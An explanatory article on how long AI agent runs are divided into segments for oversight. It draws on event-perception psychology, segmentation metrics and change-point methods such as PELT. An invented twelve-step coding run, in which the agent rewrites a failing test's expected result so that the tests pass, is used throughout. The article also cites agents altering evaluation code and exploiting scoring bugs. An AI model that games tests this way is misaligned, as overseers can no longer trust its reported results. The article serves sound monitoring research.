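# Dividing long agent trajectories into units for oversight

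## Why must an agent's behaviour be divided before it can be reviewed?

An AI agent works on a task by acting, observing the result and acting again, often many times. The people responsible for an agent will usually want to check what it did. They can read a short run from end to end, but a run of several hours or days is too long for that. A person or a program first has to divide the record into pieces that a reviewer can check one at a time. Where the record is divided affects what the reviewer notices. Methods for dividing it come from several fields, including statistics, reinforcement learning (training by reward), computer vision and the psychology of how people perceive events.

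### The agent loop and its record

In an agent built on a language model, the model receives a task and a list of tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. It writes text, often after some reasoning, and usually ends by requesting a tool. The surrounding software, called the harness or scaffold, carries out the request and adds the output (a file's contents, an error message) to what the model reads next. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), this loop runs until the agent decides it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. It can last from a handful of calls to thousands of steps.

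A robot runs the same loop with different parts. Cameras and joint sensors supply the observation, a controller picks a motor command, the arm moves, and the sensors supply a new observation. A robot may issue many commands a second, so picking up one cup can take hundreds.

An agent's **trajectory** is the ordered record of what it observed and did during a run. A **step** is the smallest recorded action in the trajectory, such as one tool call or one robot command. A **segment** is a run of consecutive steps treated as one unit for review, and a **boundary** is the point between two steps where one segment ends and the next begins. A trajectory of *n* steps has *n* − 1 places where a boundary may or may not go, so there are 2^(*n*−1) ways to divide it, or 2,048 ways for twelve steps.

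The **overseer** is the person or system responsible for judging the agent's behaviour. Overseers often rely on a **monitor**, a model or program that reads the behaviour and flags problems. A monitor has two settings that are easily confused with segment size. Its **view** is the part of the trajectory it can read when making a judgement, and its **cadence** is how often, or at which steps, it makes one. For example, a monitor could run after every tenth step, read everything since the start of the run, and judge only the latest segment.

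### How long runs have become

Most everyday runs are still short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops, whether because it finished, it asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile was over 45 minutes in early January 2026, nearly double the figure three months earlier.

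Benchmark runs are longer. On SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports medians of 39 to 42 turns for one model and 70 to 74 for a larger one. Runs by agents that operate desktop applications from screenshots are longer still, with a median of 121 steps and a maximum of 358 in *AgentHorizon* (2026). The 1,243 failed runs of web-searching agents in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average about 65,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

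Other runs are too long for anyone to read through in the ordinary way. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the UK AI Security Institute's tool for analysing transcripts, examines one attempt at a machine-learning research project. The attempt generated nearly 13 million tokens. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, whose work accounts for 89% of the tokens. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes dozens of agents working for 11 days and writing about six billion tokens to produce a computer-checked proof. At 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token (both rough assumptions, and generous ones for code), a reader would need about 650 hours for the research run and about 150 years of full-time work for the Fermat run.

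Step counts from different sources are hard to compare because one log may record each tool call and another only each message. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the often-quoted "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with a given probability. The time horizon measures task difficulty rather than an agent's step count or running time, and agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete.

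### Why a final score is too little

The easiest way to avoid reading a long trajectory is to check only how it ended, and for some purposes that is enough. The Fermat proof passed a mechanical checker, and a second program confirmed that the theorem proved was the right one, so a mathematician who wants to know whether the proof holds doesn't need the agents' history. But the checker doesn't show what else the agents did on their machines in those 11 days.

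Most tasks have a much weaker check. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a code repository, and both score zero. Passing scores can also hide important differences. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing code changes by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, although those agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), out-of-date project instructions led agents to run a test command that executed no tests but still appeared to succeed. The study detected no difference in task success, so scores alone would not have revealed the fault.

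Kirgis and colleagues argue that building better benchmarks is not enough, because agents have already altered evaluation code and exploited scoring bugs in ways the designers did not foresee. They add that no outcome check could detect an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly, because its output is the same as that of an agent that never considered it.

### Why a full reading is not enough either

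The obvious difficulty is that review takes a long time. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers checked runs from industrial workflows for fabricated information. They spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each run, and they already had a model's verdict to work from. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding runs with more than 63,000 steps. At ten minutes a run, reviewing them all once would take about 300 hours. In that study, a model drafted the annotations and people checked them. A research team can do that much checking once, but it's probably too much for a company that monitors its agents every day.

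People who read an entire run also disagree about its errors. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps and had computer-science graduate students find the root error in each, meaning the earliest decisive mistake that the agents never repaired. A median of 48 steps followed the root error. Two annotators working on the same run named the same step 40.3% of the time, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people inspected every step for errors and reached only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.538, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

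Language models read faster but do worse on this task. The model that Zhang and colleagues tested found the root error in 7.6% of runs when given the complete log in a single prompt. Their own method found it in 24.1%. It summarises segments, uses the summaries to pick out suspicious steps, and then returns to the original text of those steps. The improvement can't all be attributed to segmentation, because the method also looks up the earlier instructions that one agent gave another. Repeatedly halving the log to locate the error worked in 3.4% of runs, which is worse than leaving the log whole. So dividing a trajectory can help a reader find errors, but an arbitrary division may well do harm.

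### A run of twelve steps

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing login test. The agent reads files in steps 1–3, edits the code in steps 4–6, and runs the tests in steps 7–8, but the login test still fails. In step 9 it changes the test's expected result, and in step 10 it runs the tests again and they pass. It writes its report in steps 11–12, and the run is scored as a pass.

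Step 9 is the one an overseer would want to know about. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists this kind of behaviour as "test-oracle tampering", where the oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output is correct. The step doesn't prove cheating, because the old expected result may have been wrong and editing tests is an ordinary part of programming. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier observations of agents rewriting expected values to get a pass, but its own large comparison of agent-supported and human code changes could not settle whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do. Someone has to look at step 9 to judge it, and whether anyone does depends a good deal on how the trajectory is divided.

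| Division | Segments | Where step 9 appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every step separate | 1, 2, 3, and so on to 12 | On its own, as one entry among twelve |
| Four broad activities | 1–3 reading, 4–6 editing, 7–10 testing, 11–12 reporting | Inside "testing" |
| Test change kept apart | 1–3 reading, 4–6 editing, 7–8 testing, 9 changing the test, 10 testing, 11–12 reporting | On its own, under its own label |

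If the trajectory is divided into four broad activities, the label "testing" fits three of the four steps it covers. A one-line summary of that segment might read, "The agent ran the login test, which failed at first and later passed." The summary would be true but would leave out the fourth step, so a reviewer who read only the summaries would have no reason to stop there before going on to the report.

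**Under-segmentation** is putting several distinct activities into one segment, as the "testing" segment does here. **Over-segmentation** is the opposite fault, cutting one coherent activity into several segments. If steps 4, 5 and 6 make a single change to the login code, listing them separately over-segments the run, and the reader has to put the change back together. This is a small nuisance with twelve steps, but with 554 tool calls, a list of single steps just repeats the transcript. Over-segmentation can also mislead the reader, because step 9 alone is a small edit to one file and looks suspicious only beside the failure before it and the pass after it.

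Pilditch and colleagues count the unit of analysis, along with the model and the scoring rules, among the choices analysts make when they use a language model to help study transcripts. Even if each choice is defensible, together they can produce findings that nobody else can reproduce.

### Four uses of a unit

People divide trajectories for at least four purposes, which have different requirements: to read what the agent did, to judge it, to interrupt the agent, and to give it feedback in training.

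For **reading**, the best units are few and have names. A common choice is the phase, a segment labelled by the kind of work done in it. The four broad activities in the table are phases, and they work well as a table of contents for the login run. A reader who wants to know roughly how the agent spent its time has little need to see step 9.

**Judging** needs units that show the questionable action and the evidence about it. In the login run, these are step 9, the test results before and after it, the developer's request, and perhaps the files from steps 1–3 that would show whether the old expected result was out of date. A reviewer can be judging one step and still need to see nearly the whole run. When Anthropic studied agents built by its customers, it could not link separate requests into sessions, so it rated individual tool calls. It acknowledges that this leaves no way to see how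 actions combine into longer sequences. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that a series of individually acceptable actions can add up to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI responded by building a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it grows.

**Interrupting** an agent requires judging it before the run ends. Zhang and colleagues study completed runs, where the annotator can use the ending to work out which early step mattered, but anyone who wants to stop an agent has only the steps so far. In the login run, the "testing" segment is not visibly over until step 11 begins, and by then the expected result has changed and the tests have passed. A monitor that waits for each phase to end will always be too late to stop step 9. Asking for approval before every step avoids the delay, and Claude Code does this by default, but people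 tire of it or come to trust the agent. In Anthropic's data, newer users let the agent run with no approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They had apparently changed their unit of oversight from each step to the moments when they were needed.

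**Training feedback** has to apply to the behaviour that deserves it. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find that a single reward at the end of a run becomes less informative as the run gets longer, and that researchers respond by scoring steps along the way. The size of the scored unit matters. If a training system rewards steps 7–10 as one segment because it ended with passing tests, it strengthens both the habit of running tests and the habit of rewriting them. Scoring step 9 separately could discourage the rewriting, but only if the scorer can tell a tampered test from a corrected one.

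The login run is evidence against using one division for all four purposes, because its four phases make a good outline but are poor units for judging step 9 and useless for stopping it. Chen and colleagues give a further reason to keep training and judging apart. If the signals used to train an agent and those used to evaluate it share assumptions about what counts as progress, they can also share errors. An agent trained on rewards for "testing" segments, and then judged on the same segments by a monitor, could learn to change a test's expected results without either process detecting it.

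## Is there a correct place to cut?

Most possible divisions of the login run look wrong at a glance. Few readers would cut between steps 4 and 5, in the middle of a single change to the code. If people agreed closely enough about which cuts look right, an overseer could treat those cuts as correct and score every automatic method against them. For about fifty years, psychologists have studied how closely people agree on where to cut, though mostly using films of everyday actions rather than software logs.

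### Where viewers press the button

Newtson (1977), in *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance*, describes the method that most later studies use. He gave each viewer a button and asked them to press it whenever they judged that one meaningful action had ended and a different one had begun. He told them there was no right or wrong way to do it. An **event boundary** is the moment when an observer perceives one activity ending and another beginning. The US Army funded the work, and Newtson wanted to find out why some observers are better than others at rating a trainee's performance.

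He first checked that the presses were repeatable. In one experiment, 57 students marked eight short silent films (a woman setting a table, a man cheating on a test) and marked them again five weeks later. Some were told to mark small units, some large ones, and some whatever felt natural. The number of presses a person made correlated at .63 to .85 between the two sessions, depending on the instructions. The number of presses that fell in each two-second interval of film correlated at .61 to .63. Students who pressed often during one film also tended to press often during the others. Two viewers with different rates will therefore keep dividing a film differently, however carefully they work.

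The moments that many viewers marked as event boundaries carried more information than the moments between them. Newtson showed 79 students three still pictures from each of eight films. The students rated pictures from the boundaries, shown in the right order, 7.3 out of 9 for intelligibility, about the same as other viewers rated the complete films. They rated pictures from between the boundaries 5.0. This is encouraging for summarising a long record by a few moments, but the students had to understand a familiar action, and nobody in the films was hiding anything.

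In another, less encouraging experiment, Newtson removed short stretches of film and asked 21 people to press the button when they noticed a gap. With a third of a second missing, they noticed an average of 5.5 of nine gaps at event boundaries and only 2.9 of nine elsewhere. Longer gaps were easier to notice at the boundaries, but not between them. A gap of a fraction of a second in a film is very different from a changed test in a coding run, but the result suggests that people look least closely at the middle of a unit. Step 9 is in the middle of one if the reader sees steps 7–10 as "testing".

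### Boundaries and failed predictions

*Event Perception* (Zacks, Speer and colleagues, 2007) sets out the best-known explanation, event segmentation theory. Under this theory, people hold a working picture of the current situation, an "event model", and use it to predict what they will see next. While the predictions are accurate, the model takes in little new input. When prediction errors briefly rise, the viewer rebuilds the model from what is now in view and experiences this as the start of a new event.

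Their example is a man washing dishes. While he scrapes plates, a viewer can easily predict that he will scrape another. After the last plate, the movement stops and the viewer's guess about his goal no longer helps predict what he will do. Because prediction fails, the viewer perceives a boundary.

Zacks and colleagues support the theory with a neural network that learned to predict the movements of an animated body. Its errors were larger at the joins between actions than within them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because any action in the training data could follow any other at random, which made the joins hard to predict by design. Psychologists still disagree about the mechanism. Güler, Serin and Günseli (2025) argue in *Prediction error is out of context* that the stability of the surrounding context matters more than failed prediction, and *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms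 in the human brain* treats the signal that makes people update their event models as an open question. Engineers like the prediction account because a program can measure its own errors as a record arrives. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this with streaming video in *Online Generic Event Boundary Detection*.

If prediction plays any part, boundaries depend on what the viewer already knows. Zacks and colleagues point out that baseball fans expect the players to run off the field at the end of an inning, while a newcomer may be surprised. In the login run, a reviewer who has seen hundreds of agents update tests might read straight through step 9, but one who expected the agent to repair the login code would stop there. They would divide the run differently even if both were competent.

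### Fine and coarse units

Viewers can divide a film into the smallest units that seem meaningful or the largest, depending on which researchers ask for. In *IBES*, a study of a tool for writing instructions, participants divided a film of one task into an average of 4.6 coarse or 12.0 fine segments, and a film of another into 6.1 or 18.1. Zacks and colleagues review experiments in which the same people marked a film at both levels. The coarse boundaries tended to fall close to fine ones, as they would if viewers were grouping small actions into larger ones. Two divisions can therefore differ a great deal without either being wrong, provided that one subdivides the other.

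The level people choose also shifts with their circumstances. Newtson found that viewers used smaller units after an actor did something unexpected. In another of his experiments, viewers who would win two dollars if the actor finished in time marked 12.2 units on average, against 20.5 for viewers with nothing at stake. He attributed the difference to arousal. Both groups watched the same film, but those with a stake in the outcome divided it more coarsely, and an overseer usually has a stake too.

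Most recent studies report a figure called segmentation agreement. *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* describes how to calculate it. The researcher divides the film into one-second bins, finds the share of the group that pressed in each, and correlates each person's presses with that group profile. The researcher then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, to allow for people who press very often or very rarely. In *Dynamic data visualizations as events*, a study of animated maps, agreement averaged 0.64 in one group and 0.61 in the other, above the level that randomly timed presses produce.

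High agreement on this measure means that people recognise the same candidate boundaries, but they might still give a reviewer different segments. The average viewer of the maps pressed 11.0 times, with a standard deviation of 9.7, so some people's segments were many times longer than others'. Because of the rescaling, someone who presses five times and someone who presses twenty can both score highly, as long as each presses at popular moments.

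### What boundaries do to memory

People remember what they see at an event boundary somewhat better than what they see between boundaries. The advantage was small in Newtson's recognition test. One group of viewers recognised 70% of pictures from boundaries and 61% of other pictures, and a second group recognised 76% and 73%. *Grounding the Attentional Boost Effect in Events and the Efficient Brain* describes later studies in which researchers stopped a film about once a minute and tested viewers' memory for an object shown five seconds earlier. Viewers remembered an object better if it had been on screen at a boundary, whether or not they had looked directly at it.

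Boundaries that someone else imposes can improve or impair memory. In *Temporal Accent Structure and the Remembering of Filmed Narratives*, Boltz (1992) placed commercial breaks in a film either between episodes or within them. Breaks between episodes improved later recall, and breaks within episodes made it worse. Zacks and colleagues also describe a computer lesson on everyday procedures such as putting together a musical instrument. Learners remembered the order of the steps better when the display emphasised boundaries that other viewers had perceived, and less well when it emphasised boundaries from the manufacturer's instructions.

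Similarly, if a review tool cuts a trajectory in the middle of an activity, the reviewer may lose track of the order of events, and step 9 of the login run is hard to judge without that order.

### Agreement under instruction

Shou, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Generic Event Boundary Detection*, built a benchmark for video systems called Kinetics-GEBD from about 55,000 clips, mostly around ten seconds long. They needed annotators to settle on one level of detail, and they use a long jump to show the difficulty. An annotator could mark only the start and end of the jump, divide it into running, jumping and landing, or mark every footstep. Shou and colleagues accept all three as legitimate. They told annotators to mark boundaries "1 level deeper" than the event the whole clip shows, and gave examples of a level but no exact definition. They also told annotators to follow the dominant subject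 and ignore the background.

Shou and colleagues trained about 40 annotators on five batches of 100 clips, gave feedback after each batch, and continued with weekly audits during the real work. Five people marked each clip. To measure consistency, the researchers treated one person's marks as correct, scored another's against them with an allowed error of 0.2 to 1 second, and averaged the result over all pairs. Most clips scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers dropped those below 0.3. *GEB+* (2022) reports a fresh annotation of Kinetics clips in which nearly 90% of the new markings scored above 0.5 against the old ones and about 70% scored above 0.7.

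Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?*, reanalyzed the original annotations by dividing each clip into 20 equal bins and got a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.294. The gap between this and the consistency score comes largely from how the two are calculated. Boundaries in Kinetics-GEBD are 1.65 seconds apart on average, so a tolerance of up to a second allows many coincidental matches, and the consistency score doesn't correct for chance. Kappa does, but it allows no tolerance, so two marks a tenth of a second apart count as a disagreement if they fall on opposite sides of a bin's edge. The real level of agreement is probably between the two, and it applies to annotators who had trained for the task and clips that remained after the most ambiguous were removed.

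Long recordings are harder to divide. Shou and colleagues considered videos lasting 30 minutes to several hours but left them out, partly because nobody could mark all their boundaries and partly because "one level deeper" in such videos tends to mean a change of scene. Kang and colleagues marked 230 boundaries by hand in 13 hours of first-person video, or about one every three and a half minutes. They also asked ten people to accept or reject 100 proposed boundaries in video of this kind, and all ten agreed on only 23. A model had accepted half of those boundaries and rejected the other half, so the sample may have included more doubtful cases than usual. Still, an agent's run of several hours is much more like these recordings than like a ten-second clip.

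### Two ways to score a division

Suppose that an overseer has settled on a reference division anyway. There are two common ways to score another division against it.

Boundary scoring measures only where the cuts fall. **Precision** is the share of proposed boundaries that match a true one, and **recall** is the share of true boundaries that a proposed one matches. **Boundary F1** combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. A match can require exactly the right position or allow a tolerance of, say, one step. Some researchers give partial credit instead. *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models* (Mackenzie, Shah and Frenett, 2026) scores divisions of text by topic, giving an exact match 1 and a near miss less the further away it falls.

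**B-cubed F1** measures how closely the proposed grouping of steps matches the true one. Each step belongs to one proposed segment and one true segment. The step's precision is the number of steps those two segments share divided by the length of the proposed segment, and its recall is the same number divided by the length of the true segment. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall after each is averaged over all steps.

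Take a run of twelve steps whose true division is 1–6 and 7–12, so that the only true boundary comes after step 6.

| Proposed cuts | Boundary F1, exact | Boundary F1, within one step | B-cubed F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 3 and after 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| After 7 only | 0 | 1 | 0.86 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| After every step | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Cutting after steps 3 and 6 finds the true boundary and adds a needless one. Boundary precision is ½ and recall is 1, for a combined score of 0.67. B-cubed precision is 1 because every proposed segment lies inside a true one. B-cubed recall is ½ for steps 1–6, because each step's proposed segment contains three of the six steps in its true segment, and 1 for steps 7–12. Average recall is therefore 0.75, and the combined B-cubed score is 0.86.

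Cutting only after 7 misses the true boundary by one step, and exact boundary F1 falls to 0. B-cubed F1 stays high because step 7 is the only step in the wrong segment. Precision averages 0.857 and recall 0.861, so the score is again 0.86. The two divisions have different faults (one over-segments, the other puts a boundary in the wrong place), but B-cubed F1 doesn't distinguish them. Exact boundary F1 does, but it also gives the near miss the same score as no division at all.

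The tolerance, or how far a predicted boundary can be from the true one and still count as correct, also needs to be chosen carefully. In Kinetics-GEBD it is a fraction of the clip's length, starting at 5%, which is half a second in a ten-second clip. In a 500-step run, the same 5% would accept a boundary 25 steps from the true one. Even on short clips, boundaries that Shou and colleagues copied from unrelated videos scored 0.34 at the strictest tolerance and 0.56 at the loosest, so a score means little without a baseline to compare it with.

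### What neither score counts

The login run shows a more serious weakness. Suppose the true division keeps the test change separate: 1–3, 4–6, 7–8, 9, 10 and 11–12.

| Proposed segments | Where step 9 appears | Boundary F1, exact | B-cubed F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3, 4–6, 7–10, 11–12 | Inside "testing" | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 1–6, 7–8, 9, 10–12 | On its own | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Every step separate | On its own | 0.63 | 0.67 |

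The division that hides the test change gets the highest B-cubed F1 and ties for the highest boundary F1. The second division is untidy, because it merges reading with editing and the last test run with the report, but it keeps step 9 visible. It still scores lower on B-cubed F1 and no higher on boundary F1. Both scores depend only on the positions of the cuts, so every number in the table would be the same if step 9 had been a harmless check of a file name.

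The penalty also shrinks as runs get longer. In a 500-step run with 40 true segments, a division whose only error is merging a one-step segment into the 19-step segment before it scores 0.99 on boundary F1 and 0.998 on B-cubed F1. The merged step might be the one in which the agent deleted a repository. Giving important steps extra weight would correct the scores, but someone would have to know which steps were important before the review began.

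### Agreement or faults found

There is a reasonable case for keeping human agreement as the standard. Reviewers are people, and the memory experiments suggest that people follow a record better when it is divided where they would perceive a boundary. Agreement can also be measured on any run, including one where nothing went wrong. A test based on faults can only use runs whose faults someone has already found, so it will favour divisions that expose familiar kinds of fault.

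The argument against using these boundaries for oversight is that Newtson asked viewers when one action ended and another began, not whether the actor had done anything wrong. Most people notice the popular boundaries, but an overseer may care most about a step that most people would overlook.

When annotators share a purpose, they can agree far more closely. *INSURE-Dial* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) studies phone calls in which an AI agent checks a patient's insurance cover, and defines each phase by an item on an audit checklist, such as confirming the patient's identity. Two trained annotators labelled 50 real calls, averaging 71 turns, with a Cohen's kappa (the two-person version of the measure) of 0.95. This isn't directly comparable with Kang and colleagues' 0.294, since the labelling tasks differ, but the checklist removes much of the doubt about what counts as a unit.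 It also makes misplaced boundaries matter. One rule requires the agent to ask for certain information before the insurer gives it, so a segment that starts one turn late could leave out the question and make a proper exchange look like a breach.

Checklists are limited to what their writers foresaw. If the checklist for the login run had an item called "tests run and passed", two annotators could agree perfectly that steps 7–10 satisfied it.

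Newtson tried to connect segmentation with the quality of judgement. He filmed archers from the side, leaving the target out of the picture, and asked 58 people to mark the steps of each shot and rate the archer's skill. He then compared their ratings with the archers' actual records rather than with the observers' consensus. He concluded that observers differ in accuracy partly because they differ in how well they segment a performance, and that skilled segmentation is necessary but not sufficient for accurate judgement. The experiment doesn't show that giving observers better segments would improve their ratings, because Newtson sorted them into accurate and inaccurate only after seeing their ratings, and he called the experiment exploratory.

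A direct test would be to give reviewers the same faulty runs under different divisions, hold their reading time constant, and count the faults they find and the false alarms they raise. Zhang and colleagues came close when they compared halved logs with whole ones, though their reader was a language model. Human agreement is probably a good enough target for a table of contents, but divisions for judging an agent should be chosen by how many faults reviewers find with them, even if the chosen division looks odd to most readers. A team that has no faulty runs to test on will have to use agreement instead. It should ask people who know the task and tell them what to look for, since both knowledge and instructions change where people cut.

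## Can statistical change detection find the boundaries?

Marking boundaries by hand takes time, and even trained annotators disagree. Statistical change detection looks for boundaries without anyone having to read the trajectory. An analyst turns the trajectory into a signal, a series of numbers such as the speed of a robot's arm or a code for the type of each action. An algorithm then searches for **change points**, the times when the signal's statistical pattern shifts. If different activities leave different patterns in the signal, the change points should fall at the boundaries between them.

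### A price for each cut

The most common approach gives every possible division a cost and chooses the cheapest. The cost has two parts. One is the misfit, or how badly the numbers in each segment fit a simple description of that segment. The other is a fixed penalty, written β, for each cut:

total cost = (misfit of segment 1 + misfit of segment 2 + …) + β × (number of cuts)

Squared error is a simple measure of misfit. It is the sum of the squared differences between each number in a segment and the segment's average. Without the penalty, the division with the least total misfit would put every step in its own segment, because a single number always equals its own average.

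For example, the signal 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 has an average of 3, and every number is 2 away from it, so the squared error without a cut is 6 × 4 = 24. A cut after the third number leaves two constant segments with no error. The error plus penalty is therefore β with the cut and 24 without it, so the method makes the cut whenever β is below 24.

The signal 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 rises steadily. Its squared error without a cut is 17.5. Cutting it in the middle leaves 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, each with an error of 2. The cut therefore reduces the squared error by 13.5, from 17.5 to 4, and any β below 13.5 produces a boundary even though the signal rises at the same rate throughout.

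With β at 15, the method would cut the first signal but not the second, though this works only at these lengths. If the steady rise continues to 12, the method makes two cuts at the same β. The false boundaries come from assuming that each segment has a constant level. An analyst who expects drift can instead measure error from a straight line, which reduces the rising signal's error to zero. But the analyst has to know about the drift first, and drift is common in agent trajectories. For example, messages may grow longer over a run, or an arm may slow gradually as it nears a cup.

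### How PELT finds the cheapest division

A trajectory of 500 steps has 2^499 possible divisions, far too many to compare individually. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) introduced PELT ("pruned exact linear time"), an algorithm that finds the division that minimizes a given objective function without checking them all.

PELT builds on an older technique, dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by reusing the answers to shorter ones. Write *F*(*t*) for the cheapest cost of dividing the first *t* steps. The last segment has to start somewhere, say just after step *s*, and everything before it should already be divided as cheaply as possible. So

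*F*(*t*) = the smallest value, over all *s* before *t*, of *F*(*s*) + misfit(*s*+1 to *t*) + β

with *F*(0) set to −β so that the first segment carries no penalty. Working through a 500-step signal this way takes 125,250 comparisons.

Pruning reduces that number further. Suppose β is 10 and the algorithm reads 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 from left to right.

| Numbers read so far | Cost with no cut | Cheapest cost | Cheapest cost plus a cut at the end |
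| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | 19.2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 24 | 10 | 20 |

After five numbers, leaving them all in one segment scores 19.2. This is no longer the lowest-scoring option, but it would be again if the signal then stayed at 2.6, the average of those five numbers, for long enough. After six numbers, one segment scores 24, while cutting after the third and sixth numbers scores 20. Whatever comes next, adding those two cuts to a division that keeps the first six numbers together would lower its score, so PELT permanently discards such divisions. The rule is safe because splitting a segment never increases its squared error.

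PELT's computing time grows in proportion to the record's length if change points keep appearing as the record grows, because it then discards old starting positions about as fast as it adds new ones. When changes are rare, it discards few positions, and the time can grow with the square of the length. PELT is exact only in the sense that it finds the division with the lowest penalized misfit, given the chosen misfit measure and β.

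### Choosing the penalty

Statisticians have formulas for choosing β, usually based on the length of the signal and the number of quantities estimated for each segment. They can also compute the optimal division for every β in a range and choose among the results. Or they can tune β until the cuts match those marked by people, but annotators disagree about where to cut, even when they are looking only at a series of numbers.

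*An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (van den Burg, 2020) compared 14 algorithms on 37 series. Five people first marked the change points in each series, because there was no single true answer to test against. In *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026), annotators marked about 5,800 different change points in measurements of software speed. At least two people agreed on 3,286 of them, and five people agreed on only 618.

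*Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Eleven annotators marked 174 series, and the average F1 between one annotator's marks and everyone else's was 0.76, with a tolerance of five data points. But some annotators averaged one or two change points per series, and others as many as 14. A β tuned to an annotator who marked few change points would give very different segments from a β tuned to one who marked many.

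### Detecting a change as it happens

PELT divides a finished record, and a number that arrives late can move an earlier cut. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe a method for a signal that is still coming in. It tracks the run length, which is the number of measurements since the last change point (and has nothing to do with the length of an agent's run). Nobody knows the run length for certain, so the method keeps a probability for each possible value. When a new measurement arrives, it does the following:

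1. For each possible run length, it calculates how likely the new measurement is, given only the measurements since that supposed change point.
2. It multiplies this likelihood by the current probability of that run length.
3. It splits each result between two outcomes, a segment that continues and a segment that ends here. The share for ending is called the hazard. If segments last λ measurements on average, the hazard can simply be 1/λ.
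4. It rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The choice of λ affects how quickly the method responds. Suppose that measurements scatter around their segment's average with a variance of 1, and that the segment averages scatter around 3 with a variance of 4. The signal begins 1, 1, 1 and then jumps to 5. The table gives the probability that the current segment began with the first 5.

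| Signal so far | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 90% | 49% |
| 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 | 94% | 95% |

An overseer who wants an alert at 80% probability gets one at the first 5 if λ is 10, and one step later if λ is 100. But the first 5 might have been a glitch. If the next number is 1 again, the overseer has already received a false alarm with λ at 10. With λ at 100, the probability that nothing has changed since the start returns to 94%, and no alert is sent.

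Every method of live detection must trade false alarms against delay. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the general form, in which a detector calculates a statistic from the scores so far and raises an alarm when the statistic passes a threshold *b*. Raising *b* reduces false alarms but delays true ones. In the login run, an alarm just one step late would come as the tests passed.

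Xie proposes a different use that probably suits these methods better, which is to score a deployed model's interactions over time, for example by how often it refuses requests, and watch for a lasting shift after an update or a change in its users. Xie also points out that successive interactions depend on one another. Adams and MacKay assume that the measurements within a segment are independent, but an agent's steps plainly aren't. For example, an agent may edit a file because a test has just failed.

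### Robot movements

Change detection is most promising for robots. Their signals are already numeric, and a physical task often changes abruptly when the gripper closes or the arm stops.

*APPLD* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports an early success. One of the researchers drove a small wheeled robot for 52 seconds through a maze with four kinds of area: curved walls, an obstacle field, a narrow corridor and an open space. The researchers gave a Bayesian change-point algorithm the average and spread of the laser range readings, along with the driver's speed and steering commands, and it found four segments that matched the four areas. However, this was a single drive, and the driver had the same aim throughout, to get through the maze quickly and safely. The algorithm divided the drive by surroundings and driving style, which suited the researchers because they wanted separate navigation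 settings for each area.

Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Switch*, provide the best measurement of accuracy. They studied models that turn camera images and an instruction into several robot movements at a time, and found that errors concentrate where the robot switches between subskills such as approaching, grasping and lifting. To locate the switches, they ran PELT on two kinds of signal, the change in the arm's movement from one step to the next and the gripper command. They rescaled each signal within each demonstration so that none would dominate.

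The reference boundaries came from a simulator that produces demonstrations from scripts. Each boundary was the step at which a script moved on to a new target. Two boundaries counted as a match if they were within three steps of each other.

| Source of boundaries | Boundaries per demonstration | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random steps | 5.0 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Moments of lowest speed | 2.4 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
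| PELT | 3.8 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

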